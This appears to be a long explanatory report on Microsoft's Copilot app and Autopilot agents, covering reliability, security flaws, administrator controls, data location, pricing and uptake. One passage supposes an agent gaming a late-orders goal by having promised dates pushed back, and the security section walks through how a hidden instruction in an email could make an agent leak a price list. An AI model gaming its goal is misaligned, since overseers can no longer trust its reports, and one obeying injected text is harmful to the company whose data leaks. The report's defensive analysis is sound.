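Employers can also decide whether an Autopilot's actions get automatic approval. For an expense report, automatic approval would presumably remove step 4, the only point where anyone compares the form with the actual trip.

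### Where such agents fail

The expense report has a clear end and a natural place to check. Longer goals often have neither.

Goals are easy to misread because people leave out what seems obvious. If Dana tells Autopilot to reduce the number of late orders, it could ask the warehouse for faster deliveries. It could also ask colleagues to enter later promised dates in the tracker, which would shorten the list of late orders without getting towels to hotels any sooner. She would be alarmed to see this stated openly in a plan, but the plan might only mention "keeping promised dates up to date", which sounds like routine upkeep.

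Errors also build up. If an agent has probability p of getting each step right, and errors are independent and never repaired, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, it completes 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, 50 steps about 61%, and 200 steps about 13%.

This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because agents repair some of their errors. In Microsoft's tests of its new harness, agents usually kept trying when a tool failed. But a misunderstanding, unlike a failed tool, produces no error message. If the warehouse writes that the towels "might" arrive on the 12th and Autopilot records the 12th as a firm date, it may tell the hotel, book a delivery slot and take the order off its list of problems. Each step is reasonable given that date, and none will reveal that the date was uncertain.

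#### Passing once and passing every time

In a published comparison, Microsoft had several models attempt the same set of tasks 20 times each and counted how many tasks each model passed on every attempt. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-6 Astra on a single attempt, passing 65.36% of tasks against 58.31%, but GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and GPT-5.4 passed only 128. Claude Opus 5 passed 401 tasks at least once and 241 every time, so it failed at least once on about two-fifths of the tasks it could do. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.66 percentage points higher than Opus 5 on a single attempt, but it also passed 241 tasks on all 20.

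Twenty attempts is about a month of working days, so the second count is more relevant for a daily routine. Microsoft similarly says that a model that eventually finds the answer may be good enough if a person reviews every result. A company that chooses a model for Autopilot by its average score could pick the wrong one.

The pⁿ formula also doesn't describe these failures well. If GPT-5.4 had the same 65% chance on every task, it would pass a given task 20 times in a row only about twice in 10,000 tries, and doing so on 128 tasks would be almost impossible. Evidently it does some tasks reliably and usually fails others. This is fairly good news for users, because they can learn which tasks to hand over.

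The tasks in between are the easiest to misjudge. Suppose an agent gets a routine right 90% of the time. Dana will probably see it succeed on the first day, but it has only about a 12% chance of getting through a month of 20 working days without a mistake. One good demonstration, whether on her own screen or on a stage, is weak evidence that she can stop watching.

These scores are for models attempting set tasks, not for Autopilot working in someone's inbox. Autopilot has memory, workplace information and a person to ask, which should help, but its goals are less carefully specified than a test question. Microsoft's introduction to Autopilot gives no success rate for single tasks or for goals that last several weeks.

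#### Messages nobody wanted

Dana can throw away a poor set of slides made by Cowork, but by the time she finds out about a bad message from an Autopilot, her colleague has already read it. An Autopilot might chase someone who is on sick leave, remind a manager of a promise that the manager has already withdrawn in person, or apologize to a hotel for a delay the hotel hadn't noticed.

Even correct messages can become a nuisance. If everyone on a team of ten has an Autopilot that sends each teammate just one reminder a day, each person gets nine a day, or 90 across the team. People would probably start ignoring them or let their own Autopilots answer, and it isn't obvious that the work would then go any faster.

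Having the user approve messages first prevents much of this, but it requires their attention. At Ignite, Microsoft showed an Autopilot named Sebastian that had drafted 40 replies to Teams messages and queued them by priority for the user to edit. This is a good design because nothing goes out unread unless the user allows it. But reading 40 drafts properly takes 20 minutes at half a minute each, and the better the drafts usually are, the more tempting it is to approve them unread. If one draft in 20 contains a mistake, someone who approves all 40 without reading them has an 87% chance of sending at least one bad reply.

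### Who has it in December 2026

Microsoft employees used the desktop version of Scout before customers did. In June, the company reported that Scout was coordinating work, flagging risks earlier and keeping work moving without constant prompting. Microsoft gave no figures and mentioned no failures, so the report amounts to an endorsement of its own product.

In June Microsoft also offered Scout to a few selected customers and, as an experimental release, to organisations in the Frontier program. Employers had to set policies on their devices and formally opt in, and each user needed a GitHub Copilot licence, an odd requirement for an agent that arranges meetings. The licence requirement probably meant that many of the first users were software developers, who are more comfortable than most people with experimental tools and better at noticing when one goes wrong.

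The cloud version started again with a smaller group. Millward reported that its private preview was due at the end of September, and Spataro announced that it began reaching Frontier customers on 17 November. Microsoft has announced no later stage, and most Copilot users still can't create an Autopilot. Within Frontier, an administrator has to set up usage-based billing before employees can request access. rquickenden pointed out that the ordinary Microsoft 365 Copilot licence doesn't cover Autopilot.

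In remarks quoted by Constantin, Andreou acknowledged that the autonomy and flexibility that make a long-running agent impressive also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

Microsoft hasn't set a date for general release. Herrera reported in September that it would depend on how testers rated the new tools. Ratings from the first few weeks should show whether people find Autopilot pleasant to use and whether it saves them trouble on ordinary days. They are less likely to reveal a wrong date stored in Autopilot's memory since the first week, or a routine that fails once a month, because many testers won't have experienced the consequences yet.

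## Security and administrators' control

Autopilot's wrong dates and doubled hotel bills were accidents, but outsiders can also cause errors deliberately, because Copilot reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as incoming emails, shared documents and websites.

An outsider can steal company information through an AI assistant only if the assistant reads text the outsider supplied, has access to the information and can send it out. Consumer Copilot had no access to company files, and Microsoft 365 Copilot mostly answered questions, so it had fewer ways to send information out. The new app can read both the web and company files, run code, fill in forms and send messages, sometimes while its user is asleep.

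### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions for an AI system into material that the system will read. It is a new form of injection flaw, an old software weakness. According to stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), injection flaws arise when software fails to check its assumptions about which input is data and which is a command.

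Programmers largely know how to prevent older kinds of injection attacks. If a customer types a database command into the surname box, a well-written program stores it as a surname instead of running it. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data as firmly. It receives the user's request, Microsoft's instructions and a stranger's email as one long text, and it is trained to follow instructions. Developers can mark the email as untrusted, train the model to ignore commands in it and filter out suspicious passages. These measures stop more attacks, but they don't guarantee stopping all of them.

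Suppose an email to Dana contains an instruction, invisible on her screen, for any AI reading it to include her company's price list in its next reply. Unlike an ordinary fraudulent email, this one can work without fooling Dana, because it only has to affect the model. She may never open it, but Work IQ could retrieve it while answering her question about deliveries, or Autopilot could read it when it arrives at night.

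Attackers can also keep trying, so a 99% success rate, which would be excellent for expense reports, is poor for security. If a defence stops 99% of hostile messages and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 different ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### Copilot's record

Microsoft has repaired flaws of this kind in Copilot before. In June 2025 it disclosed a flaw, catalogued publicly as CVE-2025-32711, that could have let someone without authorisation obtain information from Microsoft 365 Copilot over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in its own cloud, and exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the advisory, lists no exploitation.

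More advisories followed in 2026:

| Flaw | Published | Severity | Part affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24307 | January | Critical (9.3) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | By Microsoft, in its cloud |
| CVE-2026-26133 | March | 7.1 | Copilot and Edge apps on phones | New versions of the apps |
| CVE-2026-26129 | May | Critical | Microsoft 365 Copilot | By Microsoft, in its cloud |
| CVE-2026-26164 | May | Critical (7.5) | Copilot's Business Chat | By Microsoft, in its cloud |
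| CVE-2026-33111 | May | Critical | Copilot Chat in Edge | By Microsoft, in its cloud |
| CVE-2026-42824 | June | Critical | Copilot's search of company information | By Microsoft, in its cloud |

MITRE's *CVE-2026-24307* gives the January score, and CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists the phone apps affected in March, and its *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) gives the 7.5 score for one of the May flaws. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* reported that none of the three May flaws was known to have been exploited when Microsoft published them.

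The security company Varonis found the June flaw. It could have exposed emails, files, passwords, access codes and calendar entries, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*.

The count of seven flaws in about a year is a poor measure of Copilot's security. Microsoft said in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* that it had already fixed the problem and was publishing the entry for transparency. A competitor that fixed its cloud service without disclosing the flaws would have fewer on record but be no safer. Fixing the service centrally also protects all customers at once. The exception was the March flaw, because a phone with an old version of the app stayed vulnerable until its owner updated it.

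All seven flaws could disclose information. Microsoft labelled two of them, in June 2025 and March 2026, "AI command injection", so prompt injection has affected the actual product as well as laboratory demonstrations. The flaws came to light before Microsoft unveiled the new app, when most people used Copilot to find and summarise things. A similar flaw in an agent that can send emails and submit forms could let an outsider act in the company's name as well as read its files.

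### Agent 365 and what it can restrict

Administrators can't restrict an agent they don't know about, so Agent 365 starts by keeping a register of agents. Microsoft calls the system a "control plane" for deploying, organising and governing agents, and put it on general release on 1 May. The register is meant to cover agents from outside Copilot too. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2026) offered Frontier customers a page showing which Windows devices were running OpenClaw, with policies to block "common ways" of running it. Support for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and Claude Code was to follow. These controls should catch most employees who install such an agent out of curiosity, but probably not those who use a personal laptop or run the agent in a way the policies don't cover.

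Each registered agent can have its own identity. Baeke (2026) built such an agent on Azure to read documents people send it, and described the setup in *Autopilots*. The agent gets a real account with a mailbox, a Teams presence and a manager in the organisation chart. A "blueprint" behind the account holds the credentials and lists the permissions that agents of this kind request. The individual agents have no passwords of their own, so there is less to steal, and they get no permissions until an administrator consents.

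After that, every agent made from the blueprint receives the same basic permissions. If 300 employees each create an agent, the administrator makes one decision for all of them, so a careless decision affects all 300 agents. Baeke's agent was custom-built, so the Autopilot in the Copilot app may differ in its details. Microsoft is developing similar accounts for agents made in Copilot Studio.

A separate identity lets administrators tell the agent's actions from Dana's, and presumably shut the agent down without locking her out. It does nothing to stop an attack, such as a hostile email that causes the agent to send out a price list, although the records will correctly show that the agent sent the list.

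Permissions limit the damage, because an agent can't reveal a file it can't open. But an attacker can use prompt injection to exploit the access an agent legitimately has, and many people can open far more files than they need. With the memo on the lowest acceptable towel price in a folder open to all staff, Dana's agent could retrieve it for an attacker as easily as for Dana.

Companies can narrow this access with Purview, Microsoft's set of tools for protecting data. In late 2025 Microsoft announced previews of two Purview features. One finds risky sharing links in SharePoint and OneDrive and repairs them automatically. The other keeps sensitive information in prompts out of searches of company files or the web. Neither would stop an agent from following a hidden instruction to use a file it is allowed to read.

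Detailed audit records let a company work out afterwards which files an agent opened and whom it wrote to, but they can't recall an email that has left the company. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) described the lack of audit detail when Copilot's Researcher agent used Anthropic's models as "concerning", and considered the feature rushed. That criticism was of an early version, and Microsoft may have added the missing detail since.

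### Settings for Autopilot

Microsoft gives administrators an Autopilot page where they handle access requests and see which groups, tools and models are most active. They must also decide who may have an Autopilot, where it may run and whether its actions need a person's approval.

Limiting who has access reduces the number of agents an attacker could reach. A company might start with ten people in purchasing and leave out the finance director, whose mailbox would be more valuable to an attacker. Each of the ten agents would be no safer, but ten are easier to monitor than a thousand. The activity figures can help administrators spot an agent that suddenly starts using an unfamiliar tool, but a single harmful email would barely show up in them.

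Cloud-only sessions keep the agent away from files and programs on Dana's laptop, so a hidden instruction can't make it delete her local documents. The agent can still reach her work in Outlook, Teams and OneDrive, where most of it is stored. Sessions on managed computers make sense when a task needs a program that is available only on those machines. The company can apply its device policies to them, but the agent can also read and damage more there.

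Manual approval is the control most likely to stop an attack that has already fooled the model. If Autopilot drafts a reply to an unknown address with the price list attached, Dana can spot the problem and reject it, whereas automatic approval would let the email go out.

Dana's approval works less well when the draft looks normal. A reply to the hotel chain's real buyer might include one sentence about the lowest price her company would accept, and she could miss it in the last of 40 drafts. It would help if each approval request showed which message had prompted the action. Approval also tends to cover only what is sent outside the company, such as emails and forms, and not the many steps an agent takes before that, such as searching files and opening web pages. If one of those steps goes wrong, there is no draft to reject.

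Microsoft says only that the setting controls whether actions are approved automatically. It doesn't say whether administrators can set different rules for different kinds of action, such as requiring approval only for messages to outsiders, payments and deletions. That is probably the most useful thing for a cautious company to find out before it starts.

### "Absolutely terrifying" and Microsoft's answer

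Andreou called autonomous agents "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin" in the remark that Constantin quoted in September. Microsoft wants to sell a solution to this problem, and it says that Autopilot runs within the "tenant security boundary" and respects the permissions and guardrails that the organisation sets.

This is an improvement on Scout, Autopilot's predecessor. Before anyone could use Scout, an administrator had to attest that the company accepted data flows outside Microsoft 365, according to Empowering.Cloud's *Microsoft 365 Compliance Digest* (2026). Microsoft mentions no such flows in its answer for Autopilot. Autopilot also compares favourably with OpenClaw, because a company may have no register, separate identity or central way to repair flaws when an employee installs OpenClaw on a laptop.

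But Microsoft 365 Copilot also worked inside the tenant, with each user's permissions, when Varonis found that it could expose emails and files, so the boundary didn't prevent that flaw. The boundary controls who can sign in and what an agent can reach. An attacker using prompt injection needs neither a sign-in nor extra permissions, because the hostile text arrives in ordinary email and the agent already has access. Microsoft's approach therefore deals well with an agent that has too much access, but much less well with one that follows an attacker's instructions.

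Varonis examined Copilot's search, and Office 365 for IT Pros criticised a research agent's records. Neither of these independent sources tested Autopilot, which has identity and approval controls that the older tools lacked or needed less. After the May flaws, VPNCentral advised reviewing which data people can access, and this advice is sound for Autopilot too.

In a proper test, outsiders would plant hostile instructions in emails, documents and websites, and testers would count how often Autopilot followed them, first with a person approving its actions and then with automatic approval. Microsoft's introduction to Autopilot gives no such figures. Without them, an administrator can know what the agent can access, but not how easily a stranger could direct it. Andreou's word seems fair for an Autopilot with broad access and automatic approval, but it is too strong for one that works in the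 cloud, can access only a few folders and needs approval before writing to anyone outside the organization.

### Where Copilot processes data

Companies also worry about where Copilot sends their information in normal use. Microsoft promises customers in the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) that it will store and process their data within those countries, a commitment it calls the EU Data Boundary. Until now the promise hasn't covered Anthropic's Claude models.

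On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would make this move "by the end of 2026". It is due to start in December, and customers who already use Claude don't need to do anything.

Lamanna also wrote that Claude was off by default in the EU and EFTA and that administrators could turn it on. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn it on there by default on 9 December unless administrators had explicitly disabled it. The dates for this change and for the move into the EU Data Boundary aren't linked, so an organisation with strict rules should confirm that its own processing has moved before it leaves Claude on.

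| Customers | Claude in Copilot | Location of processing |
|---|---|---|
| EU and EFTA | On by default from 9 December | Moving into the EU Data Boundary from December |
| United Kingdom | On by default from 9 December | Not covered by the announcement about the EU boundary |
| Most other companies | On by default since January | In January, outside Microsoft's promises to process data in the customer's country |
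| US government | Not available | Not applicable |

Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December, according to Constantin (2026). Microsoft separately offers in-country processing to customers in the UK, Australia, India and Japan, but Topedia Blog's *Reminder* (2026) noted in January that Claude was also excluded from this.

Some European companies have been using Claude outside the boundary for months, perhaps without realising it. Microsoft introduced a separate setting for Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint and turned it on by default for tenants in the EU, EFTA and the UK created after 25 March 2026. For other tenants, the default varied. Where the setting was on, processing for Excel and PowerPoint took place outside the boundary from 4 May, according to the notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. A company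 could therefore have Claude turned off in the main setting and still use it in Excel. On 9 December, Microsoft will remove the option to allow Claude only in the Office apps.

Anthropic handles this data as a subprocessor, a company that works on Microsoft's behalf under Microsoft's data-protection terms. Customers' data doesn't train the foundation models. However, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Topedia Blog, Anthropic itself has to store data for a few advanced models, outside the customer's agreement with Microsoft. The documentation gives Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as examples, and both are off by default everywhere. Other models may also be affected, so administrators should check the newer Fable 5.2 before allowing it.

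Microsoft runs some of OpenAI's models itself, and since July Copilot has also been able to use models that OpenAI operates. Empowering.Cloud warned that access to the OpenAI-operated models would start automatically for eligible customers unless their administrators refused it by 24 July. Microsoft advises administrators to check which subprocessors are on, but those who ignore a notice accept the change by default. Microsoft has now used this opt-out method for both of its main outside suppliers of models.

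Keeping data in Europe helps a company meet its legal and contractual duties, but it does not protect against prompt injection. An agent in a European data centre can still be tricked into emailing a price list anywhere in the world.

Cowork's version for US government agencies runs in the Government Community Cloud, and Microsoft planned to add GCC High, a more restricted cloud, in December. According to Microsoft's documentation, Claude was unavailable in these clouds because it lacked certification under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Administrators there did not see a switch for it.

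Cowork uses the identities, permissions and Purview controls that agencies already have, so Microsoft tells them there is "no new trust model to adopt". But agencies chose those permissions for employees, who would usually ask somebody before following a strange instruction in an email.

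## Licences and charges for use

Microsoft charges organisations a fixed monthly fee for each licensed Copilot user, plus a charge for the work Copilot's agents do. The fee covers everyday chat and help in Word. Cowork, Code and Autopilot cost extra, and the amount depends on how much people use them, so an organisation also has to decide how much its agents may spend.

### What each kind of user pays

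| User | US price per month | What the price covers | Charges for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual without a subscription | Free | Chat, images and file uploads, within limits | None |
| Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium subscriber | The price of the plan | Higher limits and Copilot in the Office apps; Researcher with Premium only | Planned |
| Employee with Microsoft 365 but no Copilot licence | No extra fee | Copilot Chat | For some agents, if the employer allows them |
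| Small business, up to 300 users | $18 per user until 31 December 2026 | Chat that can use company information, Copilot in the Office apps, agents such as Researcher | On by default for new purchases made directly from Microsoft |
| Larger organisation | $30 per user | The same | Off until an administrator sets them up |

The business prices cover Copilot alone, and the Microsoft 365 plan is extra. In a June notice to its resellers, Microsoft (2026) said the $18 price includes a 15% promotional discount, so the regular price is about $21. Cloud Factory's *Microsoft 365 Business with Copilot Becomes Permanent* lists bundles of the two for small businesses, at $23.50 for Business Standard with Copilot and $32 for Business Premium with Copilot. The Standard bundle costs $5.50 more than Copilot alone, so a firm that doesn't yet pay for Office has little reason to buy the two separately.

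Microsoft launched Premium for individuals in October 2025 at $19.99 a month in the United States, when Personal cost $9.99 and Family $12.99. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot's New Pay-Per-Use Pricing* (2026) reported in September that Microsoft would add optional charges for advanced features to these plans later that year, but had not yet announced the prices.

When GitHub introduced its own usage credits in June, it kept the separate GitHub Copilot plans at $10 or $39 a month for individuals and $19 or $39 per user for organisations (GitHub, 2026).

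### What costs extra

Microsoft charges for use in Copilot Credits, which cost one US cent each. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* lists four things that determine how many credits a Cowork task uses. For Dana's comparison of four competitors, these would be the models that do the research and make the slides, how long the agent runs, the company information it looks up, and the actions it takes, such as saving a file or sending an email. Adding a fifth competitor would raise the price. Microsoft charges for the task even if Dana can't use the result.

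The guidance also estimates the cost of building and hosting apps in Cowork and Copilot Studio. It has no separate figures for Code, but similar apps probably cost about the same. For Cowork tasks, the consultancy NPI Financial (2026) gave ranges in July:

| Function | How the customer pays | Estimated credits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Fixed fee, up to a fair-use limit | None |
| Copilot in the Office apps, Researcher, Analyst | Fixed fee | None |
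| Cowork | By use | 100–200 for a light task, 400–600 for a medium one, 1,500 or more for a heavy one |
| Building an app | By use | 250–450 for a simple app, 700–1,350 or more for a complex one |
| Hosting an app | By use | 10–50 a month for a small team's app, 3,000–5,000 for one used across a large company |
| Autopilot | By use | No estimate in the October version of the guidance |

Dana's order tracker might therefore cost a few dollars to build and less than 50 cents a month to host. Employees with a Premium licence for Power Apps, Microsoft's older app-building product, can run hosted apps without using credits, up to a limit.

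Millward reported in September that Home also comes under usage-based billing. That can apply only to Cowork, because the licence covers Chat. Even Chat has a limit on heavy use. According to Office Watch, a user who reaches it gets a warning and can either switch to Auto at no charge or pay credits to keep choosing the model. *Protect your wallet* (Niiranen, 2026) shows the message "Keep using Opus with credits". The price of Chat is therefore fixed only for users who are willing to let Copilot choose the model once they reach the limit.

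### A monthly bill for 100 users

Suppose Dana's company has 100 Copilot licences at the small-business price. Forty people each give Cowork five light tasks and two medium ones a month. Ten others run an Autopilot. The unit prices below are Microsoft's, but the amounts of use are invented. The bill excludes the underlying Microsoft 365 plan.

| Item | Assumption | Credits | Cost | Cost if use doubles |
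|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 100 at $18 | – | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Cowork | 40 people at 1,750 credits each | 70,000 | $700 | $1,400 |
| Autopilot | 10 people at 200 credits a day for 20 days | 40,000 | $400 | $800 |
| Building apps | 4 apps at 500 credits | 2,000 | $20 | $40 |
| Hosting apps | 10 small apps at 50 credits | 500 | $5 | $10 |
| **Total** | | **112,500** | **$2,925** | **$4,050** |

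Doubling the use raises the bill by only 38%, because the licences cost the same as before. With licences at $30, the bill would rise by 27%, from $4,125 to $5,250.

The Autopilot figure is the least certain. An agent that monitors messages all day could easily use 1,000 credits a day instead of 200. Ten such agents would then cost $2,000 a month, more than all 100 licences combined.

A company can also buy a year's credits in advance, at a discount that ranges from 5% for 300,000 credits to 20% for 300 million. Unused credits expire at the end of the year. Dana's company would use 1.35 million credits a year, which would cost $13,500 without a discount. The 1.5 million package costs $14,100 after its 6% discount, so it would save money only if use grew by more than about 4%.

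### Budgets, limits and reports

Microsoft calls managing these costs "FinOps for AI", from "financial operations". Microsoft (2026) describes it as finance, IT, engineering and business teams working together to control AI's costs and judge its value. Administrators do most of this work on a page called Cost Management.

Administrators create spending policies, which determine who may use credits, on which services, up to what amount and from which account. A company can limit spending in total, by department or by person, and set an alert at, say, 80% of the budget. Employees can see how many credits they have left and request more. The reports break spending down by user, group, service and agent. Microsoft calls the overview "real-time", but Heil (2026) found in *Copilot Spending Policies* that it refreshes every four hours. An administrator who relies on it could therefore learn hours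 late that an agent is overspending, so there is good reason to set a hard limit as well.

When an administrator creates a policy, the option to admit new services as Microsoft releases them is on by default. Niiranen found 14 services listed in his own tenant and asked who would be "reckless enough" to leave the option on. If an employee comes under several policies, the highest personal limit reportedly applies, so a high limit for a test group could override a lower one for the whole company.

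Setting a limit of zero may not turn the charges off. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*, reported that resellers can turn them off this way, but Heil cites an administrator whose system rejected zero and required at least 2,000 credits per user. Heil advises companies that want only the fixed-price features to keep their users out of spending policies.

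### On by default for small businesses

Until the autumn, customers paid for use only if an administrator had set up usage-based billing. In September, Microsoft told small businesses that new purchases of Copilot Business, the small-business version of the licence, would come with this billing already turned on. The change would apply from 19 October to purchases directly from Microsoft and from 2 November to purchases through resellers, according to the notice reproduced in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026).

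Microsoft kept only the October date, postponing the change for resellers to 1 December and then to some time between January and March 2027 (Millward, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*, 4 November 2026). Microsoft said resellers had asked for more time to prepare. Usage charges appear on the reseller's invoice and, according to Heil, the reseller is financially responsible for them.

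The default limit is 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month. In Microsoft's example, this buys mainly 15 Cowork tasks: four rounds of preparation for customer meetings, four sessions of sorting the inbox, four reviews of sales risks, two responses to requests for proposals, and one pitch deck. That averages about 270 credits a task, so most must be fairly light. An Autopilot using 1,000 credits a day would reach the limit on its fourth day.

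For 100 users, the default allows up to $4,000 a month in charges that, in Heil's words, "nobody explicitly approved". The company pays only for what people use, and the bill in the example above is well below that limit. Heil writes that the change also applies when an existing customer buys extra seats, and that the new policy then covers all the Copilot Business licences in the tenant. A firm with 99 licences could therefore add one and open usage-based billing to all 100 people. Microsoft leaves any existing spending policy in place, so the safest course is to create one before buying.

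### For and against charging by use

Microsoft argues for charging by use because the cost of AI work varies widely. GitHub said of its own change that a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same, while GitHub paid for the extra computing. With one flat fee, Microsoft would have to charge light users enough to cover the heavy ones, or restrict the heavy ones. Lamanna told the news agency AFP that no single licence made sense for everyone and compared the new system to filling a car at the pump, according to Dawn's *Microsoft launches AI agent with pay-as-you-go pricing*.

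This is a good argument for charging by use, but the comparison with petrol omits the Copilot licence that customers have to buy before they can pay for Cowork. Someone who wants Cowork twice a month still pays the full monthly fee. Microsoft also benefits from having both charges because, as Nadella told investors in October, the combination raises average revenue per user. The credits measure the computing and other work that went into a task, and a useless report can use as many as a good one, so he wasn't quite right to add that spending is "tied directly to the value these agents deliver".

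The main objection is that bills are hard to predict. At Ignite, Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, used Copilot to prepare a speech, with slides, a spreadsheet and a 3D demonstration. This took two hours and used about 10,000 credits, or $100. *Meter Made* (Shelton, 2026) applied that figure to an organisation with 6,000 licences. If one employee in ten did as much once a week, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year, compared with $2.16 million for the licences. Althoff's demonstration was probably more demanding than most people's weekly work, so Shelton's total illustrates a risk rather than predicting a likely cost. NPI Financial's estimate was lower, but it still found that even moderate use could add 75% to the cost of the licences.

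Cheaper models may not solve the problem. Shelton cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the computing cost of each agent workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as the price per token falls, because agents will use many more tokens.

Limits make the bill predictable, but they can also stop people from using the product. Chris Regan, who runs a company that resells Microsoft's products, told Millward that most of his customers stay within what their licences cover. But some employees he would never have expected to use agents reach their quota a week into the month and keep asking for more. This suggests the charges haven't put off people who already find agents useful. It offers little evidence about people who never try Cowork because they have to ask for a budget first, and their employers may never find out what they would have done with it.

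Autopilot makes budgeting even harder. Dana can decide whether a Cowork task is worth $5 before she starts it, but an Autopilot starts work on its own. Its user can control the cost only by narrowing its goal or setting a limit, and the limit may stop it mid-month before it has finished a task such as replying to a hotel.

### The Australian case over consumer prices

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025 over how it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, its plans for individuals and families. The annual price of Personal had risen from A$109 to A$159, and the price of Family from A$139 to A$179. The regulator alleged that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them their only options were to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot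 at the old price, but according to the regulator, subscribers saw it only after they had started to cancel.

Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to a Classic plan. The court still had to decide whether Microsoft had broken the law.

In July 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was investigating a similar complaint that Microsoft had misled customers about the price rise and obscured the cheaper Classic plan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

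## Uptake and competing all-in-one apps

Herrera reported in his article on the planned app that under 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers, or at most about 20 million people, paid for Copilot in May 2026. Two months later, Nadella announced over 30 million paid seats, nearly 7% of the same 450 million. Microsoft had added about 10 million seats in one quarter, more than twice the previous quarter's number.

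Microsoft gave no new total with its autumn results. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, confirmed this when an analyst asked on the October earnings call, and said the company had talked instead about "momentum in revenue and usage". *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) lists the figures Nadella gave instead, which were mostly growth rates. Daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and automated tasks had nearly doubled since July.

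The 5% growth in Microsoft 365 commercial seats reported in October covers seats with or without Copilot, so it does not measure Copilot uptake. Herrera (2026) wrote in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that the growth reflected sales of Copilot. According to the Microsoft transcript, however, Hood attributed it mainly to plans for small businesses and frontline workers, and credited Copilot and other premium products with raising revenue per user. She also said that Microsoft 365's business revenue had beaten expectations because of GitHub Copilot, which remains outside the super app.

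### Licences, monthly users and daily users

| Measure | Whom it includes | What Microsoft has published |
|---|---|---|
| Paid seat | Everyone with a licence, even if they never open Copilot | Over 30 million for Microsoft 365 Copilot (July 2026) |
| Monthly user | Anyone who uses Copilot at least once in a month | 150 million for all Copilots together, including the consumer chatbot (October 2025) |
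| Daily user | Anyone who uses Copilot on a given day | Growth only, with no starting number (October 2026) |

Investors care most about seats because each one brings in a monthly fee whether or not anyone uses it. The share of licence holders who use Copilot on an ordinary working day would best show whether people find it useful. Microsoft's October growth rates don't reveal that share, since the number of daily users may have grown because more people had licences, because licence holders used Copilot more often, or both.

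Nadella came closest to giving a rate of use in July, when he said that the time customers take to reach "high usage" had fallen from months to days. Microsoft defines "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. A company can meet that threshold with little daily use. If 85 of a company's 100 licence holders each ask Copilot one question a month, the company qualifies, although only about four people use Copilot on a typical working day. Two more people a day would increase daily users by 50%.

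He also said that average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams". He presented this as a measure of how intensively people use Copilot, so it probably leaves out licence holders who don't use it at all. The comparison would be impressive if it included them, since most office workers can hardly avoid their email.

Nadella also did not specify in October whether "daily users" includes people on the free versions. If it does, the August merger of the consumer and work apps may have affected the count. Free users can make a large difference to such counts. For example, GitHub Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers according to Herrera's May report and 50 million users according to the July call, so fewer than one in ten of its users may be paying.

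### Consumer Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini

Chatbots' popularity is hard to compare because companies count users differently. OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google reports monthly users of Gemini. The weekly measure is stricter, because someone who opens a chatbot once in October counts as a monthly user for October but as a weekly user in only one week of it.

October 2025 is the best month for a comparison:

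| Assistant | October 2025 | Latest figure | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Microsoft's Copilots | 150 million | – | Monthly |
| Gemini app | About 650 million | 1 billion (October 2026) | Monthly |
| ChatGPT | 800 million | Over 1.2 billion (December 2026) | Weekly |

Microsoft (2025) reported 150 million monthly users across the Copilot family. That total includes people who used only the work or coding assistants, so the consumer chatbot had fewer. ChatGPT had more than five times as many users in a week as the whole Copilot family had in a month. Microsoft also reported 900 million monthly users of AI features across all its products, but that figure covers much more than its chatbots and isn't comparable with ChatGPT's.

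The gap has probably grown, since both rivals have added hundreds of millions of users. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) quotes Google's parent company as saying that Gemini has reached one billion users, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that these are monthly users. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry, reports that ChatGPT's voice mode alone had 250 million weekly users in November.

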